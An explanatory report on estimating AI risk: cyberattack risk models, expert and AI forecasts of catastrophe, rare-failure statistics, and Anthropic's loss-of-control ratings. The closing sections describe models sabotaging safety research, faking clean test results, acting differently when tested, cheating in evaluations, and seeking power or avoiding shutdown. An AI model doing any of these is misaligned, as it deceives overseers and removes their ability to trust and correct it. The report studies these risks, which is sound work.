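Multiplying the most likely values can also give too high an estimate. With AI as of October 2025, the simulated experts' most likely values for the nine ransomware steps multiply to about 11%. But the most common result in the simulation was only 1.6%, and 90% of the results fell between 0.4% and 15%. A low draw at any step lowers the product, and with nine steps there is usually at least one low draw.

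In 90% of the simulations, total damage was between about $9 million and $1.7 billion a year, or between $30 million and $2.9 billion for AI that had saturated both benchmarks. These ranges are wide, but a regulator that trusted the inputs and would tolerate $5 billion a year from this kind of attack could conclude that even the saturated case was acceptable. If it would tolerate only $200 million, it could not tell whether that case was acceptable, because $200 million falls within the range.

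### Results for nine kinds of attack

Combining types of attacker, target and method could produce hundreds of scenarios. The team worked with four cybersecurity experts to narrow them to nine, favouring attacks common in the past and those where it expected AI to help.

| Attacker | Target | Attack | Expected damage with AI of October 2025, compared with none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur with up to $1,000 | Small and medium-sized companies | Phishing, then redirecting invoice payments | Higher, by the most of the nine |
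| One to three criminals with about $10,000 | Clinics, schools, law firms | Stealing data with bought passwords, then extortion | Higher |
| One to three criminals with about $10,000 | Small and medium-sized companies | Phishing for passwords to sell | Higher |
| Criminal group of about ten | Banks, retailers, internet companies | Flooding a service with traffic | Higher |
| Criminal group of about ten | Small and medium-sized companies | Ransomware | Higher |
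| Criminal group of about ten | Large companies | Ransomware | Lower |
| Leading state-level hacking team | Regional electricity company | Sabotage | Higher |
| Leading state-level hacking team | Major electricity company | Sabotage | Higher |
| Top unit of a leading state | Weapons manufacturer | Stealing designs with malware that rewrites itself | Lower |

In some attacks, the increase comes mainly from AI bringing in more attackers, and in others it comes mainly from AI improving their chances of success or raising the damage. The number of attempts per group was never the largest factor, because the simulated experts thought that attacking more often would bring more attention from the police. AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones.

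The team included pairs of small and large targets to see whether AI would let attackers move up to bigger victims. It found no clear sign of this for ransomware and mixed results for electricity companies. Better AI drew relatively more attackers to the large electricity company, but successful attacks on it increased less than those on the small one.

The two decreases are doubtful because they come partly from a flaw in the estimates. The simulated experts thought AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, which is possible, but they also left out rare, costly attacks. Suppose an attack usually costs $1 million but costs $50 million one time in ten, for an average of $5.9 million. If a simulated expert estimates that the same attack with AI would cost "between $1 million and $3 million", the average falls by two-thirds, to around $2 million, even though the typical attack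 has become more expensive. The average falls only because the estimate omits the $50 million case. Murray and colleagues found that the simulated experts often narrowed the ranges in this way.

They advise against using the exact figures for decisions and suggest relying on comparisons and directions instead. Avoiding the exact figures is sensible, but this flaw can also reverse the direction of a result, so a developer would need to check the reasons behind each result before relying on its direction.

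### How uncertainty grows

The more steps a risk model has, the more places there are for errors. Suppose a model multiplies five probabilities, and each estimate could be too high or too low by a factor of 2. If the errors all go in the same direction, the result could be off by a factor of 2^5, or 32. If the errors are independent, they tend to partly cancel out. On a logarithmic scale, the combined uncertainty is then the square root of the sum of the squared individual uncertainties, which gives a factor of 2^√5, or about 4.7.

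Applied to the $20 million from the first example, the independent case gives a range from about $4 million to $94 million. If the errors move together, the range runs from about $600,000 to $640 million. A developer with a tolerance of $100 million a year would be within it across the whole of the first range, but could draw no conclusion from the second. (A step with a 60% chance of success can't really be twice as likely, so the upper ends are somewhat exaggerated.)

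Real errors are probably somewhere in between. Someone who overrates AI at one step is likely to overrate it at the others. SaferAI's simulation allows for this by taking all the inputs in each run from the same expert, so that no run mixes optimists' estimates with pessimists'. But it can't allow for mistakes that all the experts share. For example, weak capability elicitation lowers an AI system's benchmark scores, which lowers every estimate in the risk model. Murray and colleagues expect that this uncertainty would outweigh every other input if they added it to their networks.

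### Coarse bands instead of precise probabilities

Given this much uncertainty, precise-looking numbers may not be worth the effort. Wisakanto and colleagues (2025) adapted probabilistic risk assessment, the engineering practice of calculating an accident's probability from the steps that lead to it, to AI in a less precise way. As Murray and colleagues describe it, an assessor first lists the dangers that could arise from an AI system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular subjects and what its surroundings allow it to do. The assessor then uses event and fault trees to trace how each danger could lead to harm, and considers what might make it spread, such as people deliberately exploiting it.

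The assessor places each scenario in a likelihood band that spans whole orders of magnitude and in a severity level ranging from marginal to globally catastrophic. A risk matrix with ten levels combines the two. The likelihood comes from three terms:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(someone misuses it, if it exists) × P(harm, if someone misuses it)

Multiplying invented probabilities of 90%, 10% and 2% for three steps gives 0.18%, which would fall in a band from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. An assessor who put the last step at 5% would get 0.45% and choose the same band.

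This approach covers more ground than SaferAI's and implies less precision. Because it starts with what the AI system can do, an assessor is also less likely to overlook a new kind of attack just because criminals have never tried it. But the list of scenarios can become overwhelming, as Murray and colleagues point out. A band ten times wide would also often fail to show a rise from $20 million to $48 million, and a defender would learn little from three broad terms about which step to block. Even bands this wide may be too narrow, since five independent steps that are each uncertain by a factor of 2 already produce a range more than 20 times wide.

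The coarse approach works well for checking a risk against a developer's tolerance when the two are far apart. If a developer will accept no more than a 1 in 10,000 chance, a scenario estimated at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 is clearly unacceptable, and refining the estimate would waste time. SaferAI's method is more useful when the estimate is close to the tolerance, or when someone needs to know which safeguard would reduce the risk.

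### Attacks outside the nine

A developer deciding whether to release a model would want to know the total risk, which nine scenarios can't provide. Murray and colleagues had to define each attack narrowly to make their questions answerable. The $102 million baseline covers about ten groups that use one method of entry against companies of one size. They cite estimates that cybercrime costs hundreds of billions of dollars a year in total, so this scenario accounts for at most about a tenth of one per cent. More scenarios would help, but each one takes weeks of work.

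New kinds of attack are harder to include. If amateurs never attack uranium plants today, the baseline number of attackers is zero, and multiplying that by any uplift still gives zero, so the team would have to estimate the new number from scratch. Murray and colleagues concede that their selection favours attacks that are already common, but think this may be justified for a forecast of the next twelve months, when new attacks will probably make up a small part of the risk. That is plausible for ordinary cybercrime but much less reassuring for catastrophic risks, where the main concern is often something that has never happened.

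The estimates also assume that attackers have full use of an AI system's dangerous abilities, regardless of the developer's safeguards. In the terms of the risk standards, they measure inherent risk rather than residual risk. The team justifies this by noting that determined users can still get around most safeguards, and says it could add a term for the chance that they succeed. A developer would need that term to show that its safeguards had brought the risk within a tolerance.

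These models also assume that defenders don't adapt. If companies used AI to fix their software faster, attackers' success rates might rise less than the experts expect, or even fall.

### Steps that depend on one another

In an earlier paper from the same organisation, Touzet and colleagues complained that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook dependencies between events. Ignoring these dependencies can change an estimate substantially. Suppose that half of all attackers are skilled and have a 90% chance of succeeding at each of three steps, while the other half are unskilled and have a 10% chance at each. The average chance at each step is 50%, and multiplying three of those gives 12.5%. But the skilled half succeed at all three steps 73% of the time and the unskilled half almost never do, so the actual overall chance of success is 36.5%, nearly three times as high.

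SaferAI addresses part of this problem by asking experts for the probability of each step given success at the step before. In this example, an attacker who has passed the first step is probably skilled, so the right answer is 82% for the second step, not 50%, and 89% for the third. Multiplying the three probabilities then gives the correct 36.5%. This works only if experts update their view of the attacker at each step. An expert who keeps imagining an average attacker will still answer 50% each time.

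The method doesn't capture dependence between the chance of success and the number of attackers. If ransomware became twice as profitable, more groups would presumably take it up. In the worked example, a rise from 100 groups to 150 would increase the estimate from $48 million to $72 million. Higher losses might also lead companies to spend more on defence, which would bring the estimate back down. Statistical tools can link inputs in this way, but the experts would then also have to estimate the strength of each link.

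### Rare and very large losses

Some damage is heavy-tailed, meaning that a few extreme events account for much of the total. For example, if a type of attack costs $1 million in 999 cases out of 1,000 and $10 billion in the remaining case, perhaps because the malware spreads around the world, the average is about $11 million per attack. An expert who estimated $1 million by picturing a typical attack would miss about 91% of the expected damage. The expert would be slow to discover the error from experience, because with 20 such attacks a year, 98% of years would pass without a $10 billion case.

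SaferAI asks experts how uncertain they are about the average damage from an attack, not how much damage a single attack could do. Murray and colleagues say that this probably underestimates total damage where damage is heavy-tailed, and they recommend separate risk models for extreme events. They also want their method to estimate the probability that damage in a year will exceed a given amount, which a developer could compare directly with a risk tolerance. The nine risk models give only expected damage.

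### Testing the estimates

One argument for quantifying risks is that numerical predictions can be shown to be wrong. If a risk model predicts that AI will multiply the damage from an attack by ten and the damage hardly changes, the modelers have to explain why. A prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is much harder to refute. Murray and colleagues offer a testable prediction that once AI systems saturate BountyBench, companies that track cybercrime should be able to see a substantial increase in attacks per ransomware group.

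Even this test would be hard to interpret, because criminals' habits are changing at the same time as AI, and a rise in attacks could have causes other than AI. The team also plans to predict the results of uplift trials. That test would be easier to interpret, because a trial can isolate the effect of AI on a single step.

### Asking experts for the final answer

Some critics think it is a mistake to split the risk into steps. In an online discussion of SaferAI's work, one argued that experts would answer more accurately if the team described an AI system to them in detail and asked how much damage they expected it to cause in a year. The experts could then allow for more attackers taking up a profitable crime, companies strengthening their defences, governments stepping in, and anything else the formula leaves out. The critic still wanted experts to explain their reasoning, with calculations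 where useful, but doubted that multiplying a few inputs would teach anyone much about a problem as messy as cybercrime.

SaferAI's researchers replied that the experts in their workshops found narrow questions easier to think about and agree on. They also cited older studies in which people estimated better when they broke a problem into parts, though they acknowledged that these studies might not apply to AI and that errors in combining the parts might cancel out the benefit. Their firmer argument was that a single figure for total damage doesn't show where the risk comes from, so defenders can't use it to decide what to fix.

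The critic objected that if experts agree about every step but disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the steps fit together, and the organisers settled that question for them by choosing the formula. The researchers answered that experts facing a broad question may disagree only because each is imagining a different attack. Both can happen, and asking the same experts about the individual steps and about the total would show which matters more.

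SaferAI wants to ask experts for the total directly and use their answers to correct its risk models, but has so far lacked the time and money. The comparison would be informative even if neither answer was very accurate. If multiplying the steps gave $48 million a year, but the same experts expected $200 million when asked directly, the researchers could ask them why. The experts might have in mind new attackers that the formula leaves out, or they might not have thought the steps through.

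## Expert judgement and forecasts

Researchers can't estimate how often AI catastrophes happen by counting past ones, so they rely on expert elicitation, a structured procedure for getting probabilities from people who know the subject. SaferAI used it to get probabilities for the steps in its risk models, while others ask experts for the probability of the catastrophe itself.

Experts can start from a reference class, meaning a set of similar events with a known frequency. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* combines reference classes with historical cases and expert judgement to estimate the yearly chance that a lone attacker starts an epidemic. An expert might count past laboratory leaks and biological attacks, then adjust for what has changed since. Experts are likely to disagree most about the adjustment, since past attackers had no capable AI model to help them.

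### Asking experts in rounds

If experts simply met and talked, the most confident person might sway the rest. The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is designed to prevent this while still letting experts learn from one another. Hemming, in *The IDEA Protocol and performance weighting for expert elicitation*, describes five steps:

1. The organisers recruit a diverse group of experts.
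2. Each expert investigates the question alone and gives a private, anonymous estimate.
3. The organisers combine the estimates and show the experts how theirs compare with the others.
4. A facilitator leads a discussion, in which experts share their reasons and evidence.
5. Each expert gives a second anonymous estimate, and the organisers pool these into a final figure.

In step 2, experts typically give a range and a level of confidence along with their best guess, as SaferAI's experts did. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, written for conservation researchers, argues that this structure reduces bias and makes judgements more accurate. During the discussion, two experts often find that they disagreed only because they had read the question differently. Those who still disagree can keep their original numbers.

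The result also depends on how the organisers pool the estimates. Suppose five experts put the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.3%, 1% and 10%. The median is 0.3% and the mean is about 2.3%, so a developer that tolerates a risk of up to 1% a year would be within its limit using the median but over it using the mean. If each expert is equally likely to be right, the mean is the correct probability, but one careless answer can dominate it. Most published forecasts of AI catastrophe are medians, which barely reflect how high the highest estimates are.

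### Scoring a forecaster

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score. For each question, the scorer takes the forecast probability, subtracts 1 if the event happened or 0 if it didn't, and squares the result. The forecaster's score is the average over all questions, and lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

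The Brier score, on which lower is better, rewards forecasters for reporting what they actually believe. Someone who believes an event is 80% likely can expect a score of 0.16 by saying so, but 0.20 by exaggerating to 100%. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger used Brier scores to compare AI models with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. The best model they tested, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101, somewhat worse than the superforecasters.

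### What an expert panel expects

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and test predictions, regularly surveys a panel of AI experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's 339 members as coming from industry, academia and policy. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute asked them how likely AI was to cause a global catastrophe, which it defined as the death of more than a tenth of the world's population (over 800 million people today) within five years.

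The median expert put the chance at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). If the risk were the same every year, 2% by 2050 would be about 0.08% a year, or roughly 1 in 1,200.

The experts also answered for two imagined futures. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or beats the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives their median answers:

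| Assumed AI progress | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| No assumption | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

An expert who came to believe that progress would be rapid might more than double their 2050 estimate without learning anything new about how AI causes harm.

### How much the wording matters

In the same survey, the institute asked about a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. The experts' estimate of the chance of an AI disaster by 2050 is therefore either 2% or 62%, depending on how "disaster" is defined.

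Another survey's findings seem far more alarming. The University of Queensland (2026) and MIT questioned 272 AI experts using Delphi, an older method related to IDEA. The experts answered anonymously over three rounds, and the researchers published only combined results. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that the experts gave 18 of 24 areas of AI risk at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. But an outcome could count as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people or caused more than $100 billion in financial losses, and the second threshold is much easier to reach.

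One panellist, quoted by the marketing news site PPC Land, called a question in the study "severely flawed" because AI had already done substantial harm. If 200 graphic designers who earned $50,000 each lost a year's work to AI, the panellist wrote, the damage would exceed $1 million even if the rest of society benefited. By the same arithmetic, two million people losing a year's work at that salary would cost $100 billion. Experts who counted lost wages were in effect answering a different question from those who didn't.

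### Dario Amodei's 25%

The best-known number from an executive is even harder to interpret. An interviewer at a September 2025 event asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for his "p(doom)", slang for the probability that AI destroys humanity. According to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), he said he hated the term, then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well".

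Those words specify neither an outcome nor a date. The Forecasting Research Institute reported them as a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* describes the bad outcomes as including badly misused AI and threats to the systems that society depends on. The broader reading seems more natural, since Amodei's two percentages add up to 100, leaving no probability for outcomes in between. A lasting dictatorship built with AI would presumably count as going really badly, but it would not meet the expert panel's definition unless it also killed a tenth of humanity. Amodei's 25% and the panel's 2% may therefore conflict less than they appear.

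Fortune (2023) quoted Amodei as putting the risk that "this will go wrong" at "maybe 10% or 20%". He may have become more worried since, or may have had a different outcome in mind.

Other insiders have been more specific. In a post that drew wide attention in September 2026, Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work on neural networks, has estimated a 10% to 20% chance of extinction, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). He has also said that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate" (Harford, *The problem with P(doom)*, 2026).

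### A large epidemic in 2028

Forecasts about a single kind of harm can be more precise. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, along with 22 leading generalist forecasters, for the chance that humans cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then asked how the answer would change if AI reached certain abilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises the experts' answers:

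| Assumption | Median probability for the year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but AI companies prevent users from bypassing safeguards, and the law requires DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders | 0.4% |

In the second and third rows, the experts gave a slightly lower probability in a world where half of non-experts can make influenza than in one where AI does well on a written test, even though the first sounds much more dangerous. They may have taken the test result as a sign of much broader ability. Or they may have raised their estimates about fivefold for anything that sounded alarming, in which case the differences between the rows mean little.

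Most of the experts expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. A later survey casts doubt on whether the experts' estimate should now be 1.5%, the figure they gave for that scenario. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 superforecasters and specialists about 2028 in connection with Active Site's laboratory trial. Their median was again 0.3%, even though AI had already passed the virology test. This survey had different respondents and also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage, but it still suggests that people's forecasts after an event don't always match what they said they would forecast if it happened.

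Respondents' estimates also varied widely around the median. The middle half of the 77 answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. For an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, those probabilities imply expected tolls of five and 1,000 deaths a year. After learning that AI had not measurably helped novices in the trial, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimates, 30 kept them and nine raised them. The median fell to 0.2%.

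The same survey provides a rough link between uplift and total risk. Forecasters imagined a repeat of the trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. Their median for the epidemic rose only from 0.3% to 0.7%, presumably because they thought that other obstacles would still stop most attackers, or that many outbreaks would have nothing to do with novices. (The question also covered accidental leaks.)

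### Forecasts by AI models

Human panels are slow and expensive, so in September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, a dashboard of forecasts by AI models. It uses the four models that score highest on an index of general capability, with at most one from each model family. At launch these were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. Each model searches the web and submits probabilities with a short rationale and its main sources. The institute repeats this every week and publishes the median.

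On 10 September, the models' median probability of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population was 0.01% within 12 months, 0.47% by the end of 2030 and 6% by the end of 2050. Individual forecasts for 2050 ranged fivefold, from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra), so the second digit of the 0.47% median means very little.

The institute also had each model assume that AI would improve faster over the next six months than the model expected. This raised the forecast for 2030 by a factor of 1.42. A white paper published with the dashboard adds preliminary forecasts of how the risk would change under different policies. If such forecasts were reliable, they would be the most useful part of the project, since governments can choose policies. But *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI models did significantly worse on conditional questions than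 on ordinary ones when the institute tested them about a year earlier.

On ordinary forecasting questions, the best AI systems are now about as accurate as the best people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the human forecasts dated from 2024 and came from individuals who mostly worked alone, though superforecasters do better in teams. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the institute had also listed the age of the human forecasts as a caveat. In a more recent comparison, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) found that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points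 per question, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Good Judgment's other complaint, that models can copy forecasts they have seen, matters more for AIRO. When the institute showed GPT-4.5 the prices on prediction markets, where people bet on future events, the model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. It had almost entirely copied them. AIRO's models are much newer, but they can find the expert panel's figures and Amodei's 25% online, so agreement between the models and the panel would be weak evidence that either was right.

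### What one uneventful year shows

Forecasters normally demonstrate their accuracy by naming a measurable outcome and a deadline, then waiting to see what happens. Harford observes that this is "not wholly satisfactory" when the outcome is the death of everyone. Even for a catastrophe that leaves survivors, waiting reveals very little about a forecaster's accuracy.

Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1% a year and another puts it at 1%. An observer thinks each is equally likely to be right. The first gave a 99.9% chance to a year without a catastrophe, and the second gave 99%. If the year passes quietly, the odds shift towards the first forecaster by this factor:

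0.999 / 0.99 ≈ 1.009

After one quiet year, the observer's confidence in the first forecaster rises from 50% to 50.2%. After ten, it reaches 52.3%. The observer would favour the first forecaster by ten to one only after about 254 quiet years. A single catastrophe would shift the odds by a factor of ten towards the second forecaster, but that information would come too late.

The Brier score doesn't help either. After a year without the event, the first forecaster scores 0.000001 and the second scores 0.0001, both nearly perfect, although their forecasts differ tenfold.

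Forecasts of more frequent events are much easier to check. If two forecasters gave yearly chances of 1% and 10% for some smaller harm, 24 years without it would be enough to favour the lower forecast by about ten to one. Asking many questions is faster still. Over 1,000 unrelated questions, someone who always answers 0.1% expects about one event, while someone who always answers 1% expects ten. Harford sees this as an advantage of AIRO, which also covers smaller losses of life and money that people can observe within a few years. Those results will show who understands ordinary AI accidents and attacks, but forecasters could agree about these and still disagree about how often one grows into a catastrophe.

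### Whether short-run skill carries over

In a tournament the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022, forecasters' accuracy on near-term questions gave little indication of whose views on long-term risk to believe. The 169 superforecasters and specialists answered questions about threats to humanity, and 38 of the 172 questions had known answers by the time the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The correlations between accuracy on those 38 questions and beliefs about long-term risks were all close to zero, meaning that the most accurate forecasters were not consistently more or less worried than the others.

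This shows only that the 38 questions couldn't be used to tell whose long-term views to trust, not that skill is useless for rare events. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule of predicting no change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy substantially, which is some support for using panels instead of individuals.

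Good general forecasters have done badly on AI. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when it did so, and specialists gave it 8.6%. According to Alexander, leading human and AI forecasters in the summer of 2026 gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and AI has since solved one. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated that progress more than AI experts had.

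Yet superforecasters most accurately predicted how much AI would help novices in a laboratory, and virologists did worst. Forecasters can underestimate how fast AI improves and still overestimate how much harm follows from a given improvement. The two errors would partly cancel out, but nobody knows by how much. The panel put the chance of catastrophe by 2050 at 5% in the rapid scenario, and people who underestimated progress would have reason to give that scenario more weight.

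### What an executive's number proves

When developers say the science is too young for numbers, critics can point out that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has publicly given a figure of 25% without waiting for the science to mature. If his company can call a risk "very unlikely" in a report, it could also say whether that means 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000, and give a range.

A personal hunch about the future of civilisation is a different kind of estimate from the risk of releasing a particular model, and nobody could derive the second from the first. Hinton's remarks also show that someone can state a probability while doubting that it means much. A developer could use these points to defend not giving an estimate, but they don't explain why it hasn't said how much risk it would tolerate. To state a tolerance, Anthropic would need to choose a harm, a period and a maximum probability,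 and the expert panel's questions already specify the first two.

Rough estimates can also be useful once a limit exists. The panel's estimate of 2% by 2050, or about 0.08% a year, is roughly 80 times the level that ONR's draft treats as unacceptable for accidents at a nuclear site that kill 100 or more people. The comparison is loose, because the panel's figure covers every AI developer and ONR's limit covers one site. But the risk would fall within that limit only if the experts had overestimated it by a factor of 80, and the catastrophe they were asked about would kill millions of times as many people.

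## Estimating rare failures and loss of control

Forecasters can't wait for a catastrophe to check their estimate of its probability, but a developer can test a model millions of times before releasing it. If a dangerous failure never appears in those tests, it must be fairly rare. More tests can show that a failure is rarer still, but showing that the most serious failures are rare enough would take far more tests than anyone runs.

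### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a model fails with probability p each time someone uses it, and each use is independent of the others. The chance of seeing no failures in n tests is (1 − p)^n. A tester with a clean record wants to know the highest p that is still reasonably compatible with it. By convention, this is the p at which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

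Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

If a system goes through n tests without a failure, the statistical rule of three puts a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on its failure rate. If the true rate were higher than that, there would have been less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures. Showing that a failure is rarer than one in a million therefore takes about 3 million tests without a failure.

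Even that rate may be too high for a popular model. Deployed models handle billions of queries a day, according to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025).

| Clean tests | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate, with one billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3 million |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 30,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1,000 |
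| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

A thousand failures a day would be a nuisance if they were rude answers, but could be a disaster if they were working instructions for a weapon. The true failure rate may also be far below the upper bound, or even zero, but finding no failures in testing can't show that.

If testing finds one failure, the bound rises to about 4.7/n. A developer might fix the flaw and continue testing, but the fixed model is a different model, so strictly the count of tests restarts from zero.

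The rule also assumes that the tests are independent and that testers notice every failure. Asking 3,000 questions 1,000 times each makes 3 million tests. But if failures depend mostly on the question, the evidence is closer to that from 3,000 tests, and the bound is closer to 1 in 1,000. If the grader misses half the failures, the bound doubles. Because graders can miss failures, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, treats its measured rates of cheating by models as lower bounds.

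The same arithmetic applies to aircraft. Showing by testing alone that a failure happens less than once in a billion flight-hours would take 3 billion hours without that failure, or 1,000 years for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year. Manufacturers instead calculate the rate from the failure rates of individual parts. If two parts fail independently, each about once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. AI developers have no accepted way to divide a model into parts that fail independently.

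### Extrapolating from small samples

Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, looked for a way to predict failures too rare to appear in a test. A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so a question that gets a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts will look safe to a tester who asks it once. The researchers call the chance of a harmful answer the question's elicitation probability, and they can measure it even when it is tiny.

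In a large deployment, much of the danger comes from the few questions with the highest elicitation probabilities. If Q(n) is roughly the highest one to expect among n questions, the researchers found that it tends to follow this pattern:

−log Q(n) ≈ C × n^(−k)

They estimate the constants C and k from the ten riskiest questions in the test set. In an invented example, the riskiest of 100 questions has a 1 in 10^6 chance of getting a harmful answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1 in 10^4 chance. The exponent falls by a third, from 6 to 4, and each further tenfold increase in the number of questions should cut it by a third again. The riskiest of 10,000 questions would then get a harmful answer about once in 460 attempts, and the riskiest of 100,000 about once in 60. A developer could predict this after testing 1,000 questions, without having seen a harmful answer.

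To test the method, the researchers had a model write 100,000 questions about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from small samples and compared them with the results for much larger ones. When they used 900 questions to predict the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of sample sizes, 72% of forecasts for the riskiest question were that close, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were presumably much further off. Underestimates give developers false confidence, and the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

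Jones and colleagues also tried the method on behaviour closer to loss of control. They varied the standing instructions that businesses give a model and asked it multiple-choice questions on topics such as gaining power or avoiding being switched off. Their forecasts of the model's highest chance of picking the bad option were off by 5 percentage points on average. They warn that a model's answers to such questions might not reflect what it does in more open-ended situations.

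The researchers tested forecasts only for deployments up to 1,000 times larger than the sample, whereas going from 1,000 questions to a billion is a millionfold increase. They think the pattern would hold, but checking would be too expensive.

The method also assumes that future questions resemble the test questions. This assumption fails when an attacker changes tactics after each refusal or a customer puts the model to a new use. Applying the method to live traffic, as the researchers suggest, would reduce this problem, but would not eliminate it if the model behaves differently when its inputs look like a test.

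### Anthropic's ratings of loss-of-control risk

Loss of control means harm that comes from an AI system acting against the intentions of those responsible for it. It has never caused a catastrophe, but the record is too short for us to learn much about the risk from it. If each of the four years since ChatGPT came out counts as one trial without a catastrophe, the exact version of the formula gives an upper bound of 53% on the annual probability of one. Models in most of those years were also much weaker than today's.

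Anthropic has published the most detailed assessments of this risk. It focuses on cases where a model with access to an organisation's systems tampers with them in ways that make a later catastrophe more likely, for instance by altering the results of safety research. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic gave a rise of 50% or more in the likelihood of a global catastrophe as an example of the size of effect it had in mind. This is one of the few numbers in the assessment, and Anthropic doesn't state the baseline for it. If the baseline were the expert panel's 2% by 2050, a 50% rise would add one percentage point.

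Anthropic rates the overall risk only in words. Its series of risk reports began in 2025 with Bowman, Wagner and colleagues' *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*.

| Date | Main model | Anthropic's rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
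| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Very low (at first published as "low" in the summary) |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Very low |
| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | Low |
| November 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 | Low |

Anthropic hasn't said how far apart its "low" and "very low" risk ratings are. The summary of its system card for Mythos 5 described the risk as "low" until 25 June, when Anthropic corrected it to "very low" to match the body of the document. In September, Anthropic deliberately changed its rating from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in which its models had misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. Without a definition of the two ratings, outsiders can't tell whether the risk rose by a fifth or tenfold.

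### The evidence behind the ratings

In February, Anthropic supported its rating of Opus 4.6 with four main claims. Experience with earlier models, and the incentives in the model's training, gave little reason to expect dangerous goals. Anthropic's tests had found none. The model wasn't capable enough to undermine those tests. It also had only a limited ability to reason without writing its reasoning down, or to carry out long tasks alone. Anthropic then considered its monitoring and security, and went through eight specific ways sabotage could happen.

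The third claim supports the second, since clean results are weak evidence if the model could have faked them. Both depend on the model's limits, so the argument gets weaker as models improve, even if nobody finds signs of bad intent. Anthropic reasoned similarly in April when it rated Mythos Preview as riskier than its predecessors because it was more capable and people used it with less supervision. The company also admitted errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It thought these errors posed no significant danger at that level of capability but would be unacceptable with stronger models.

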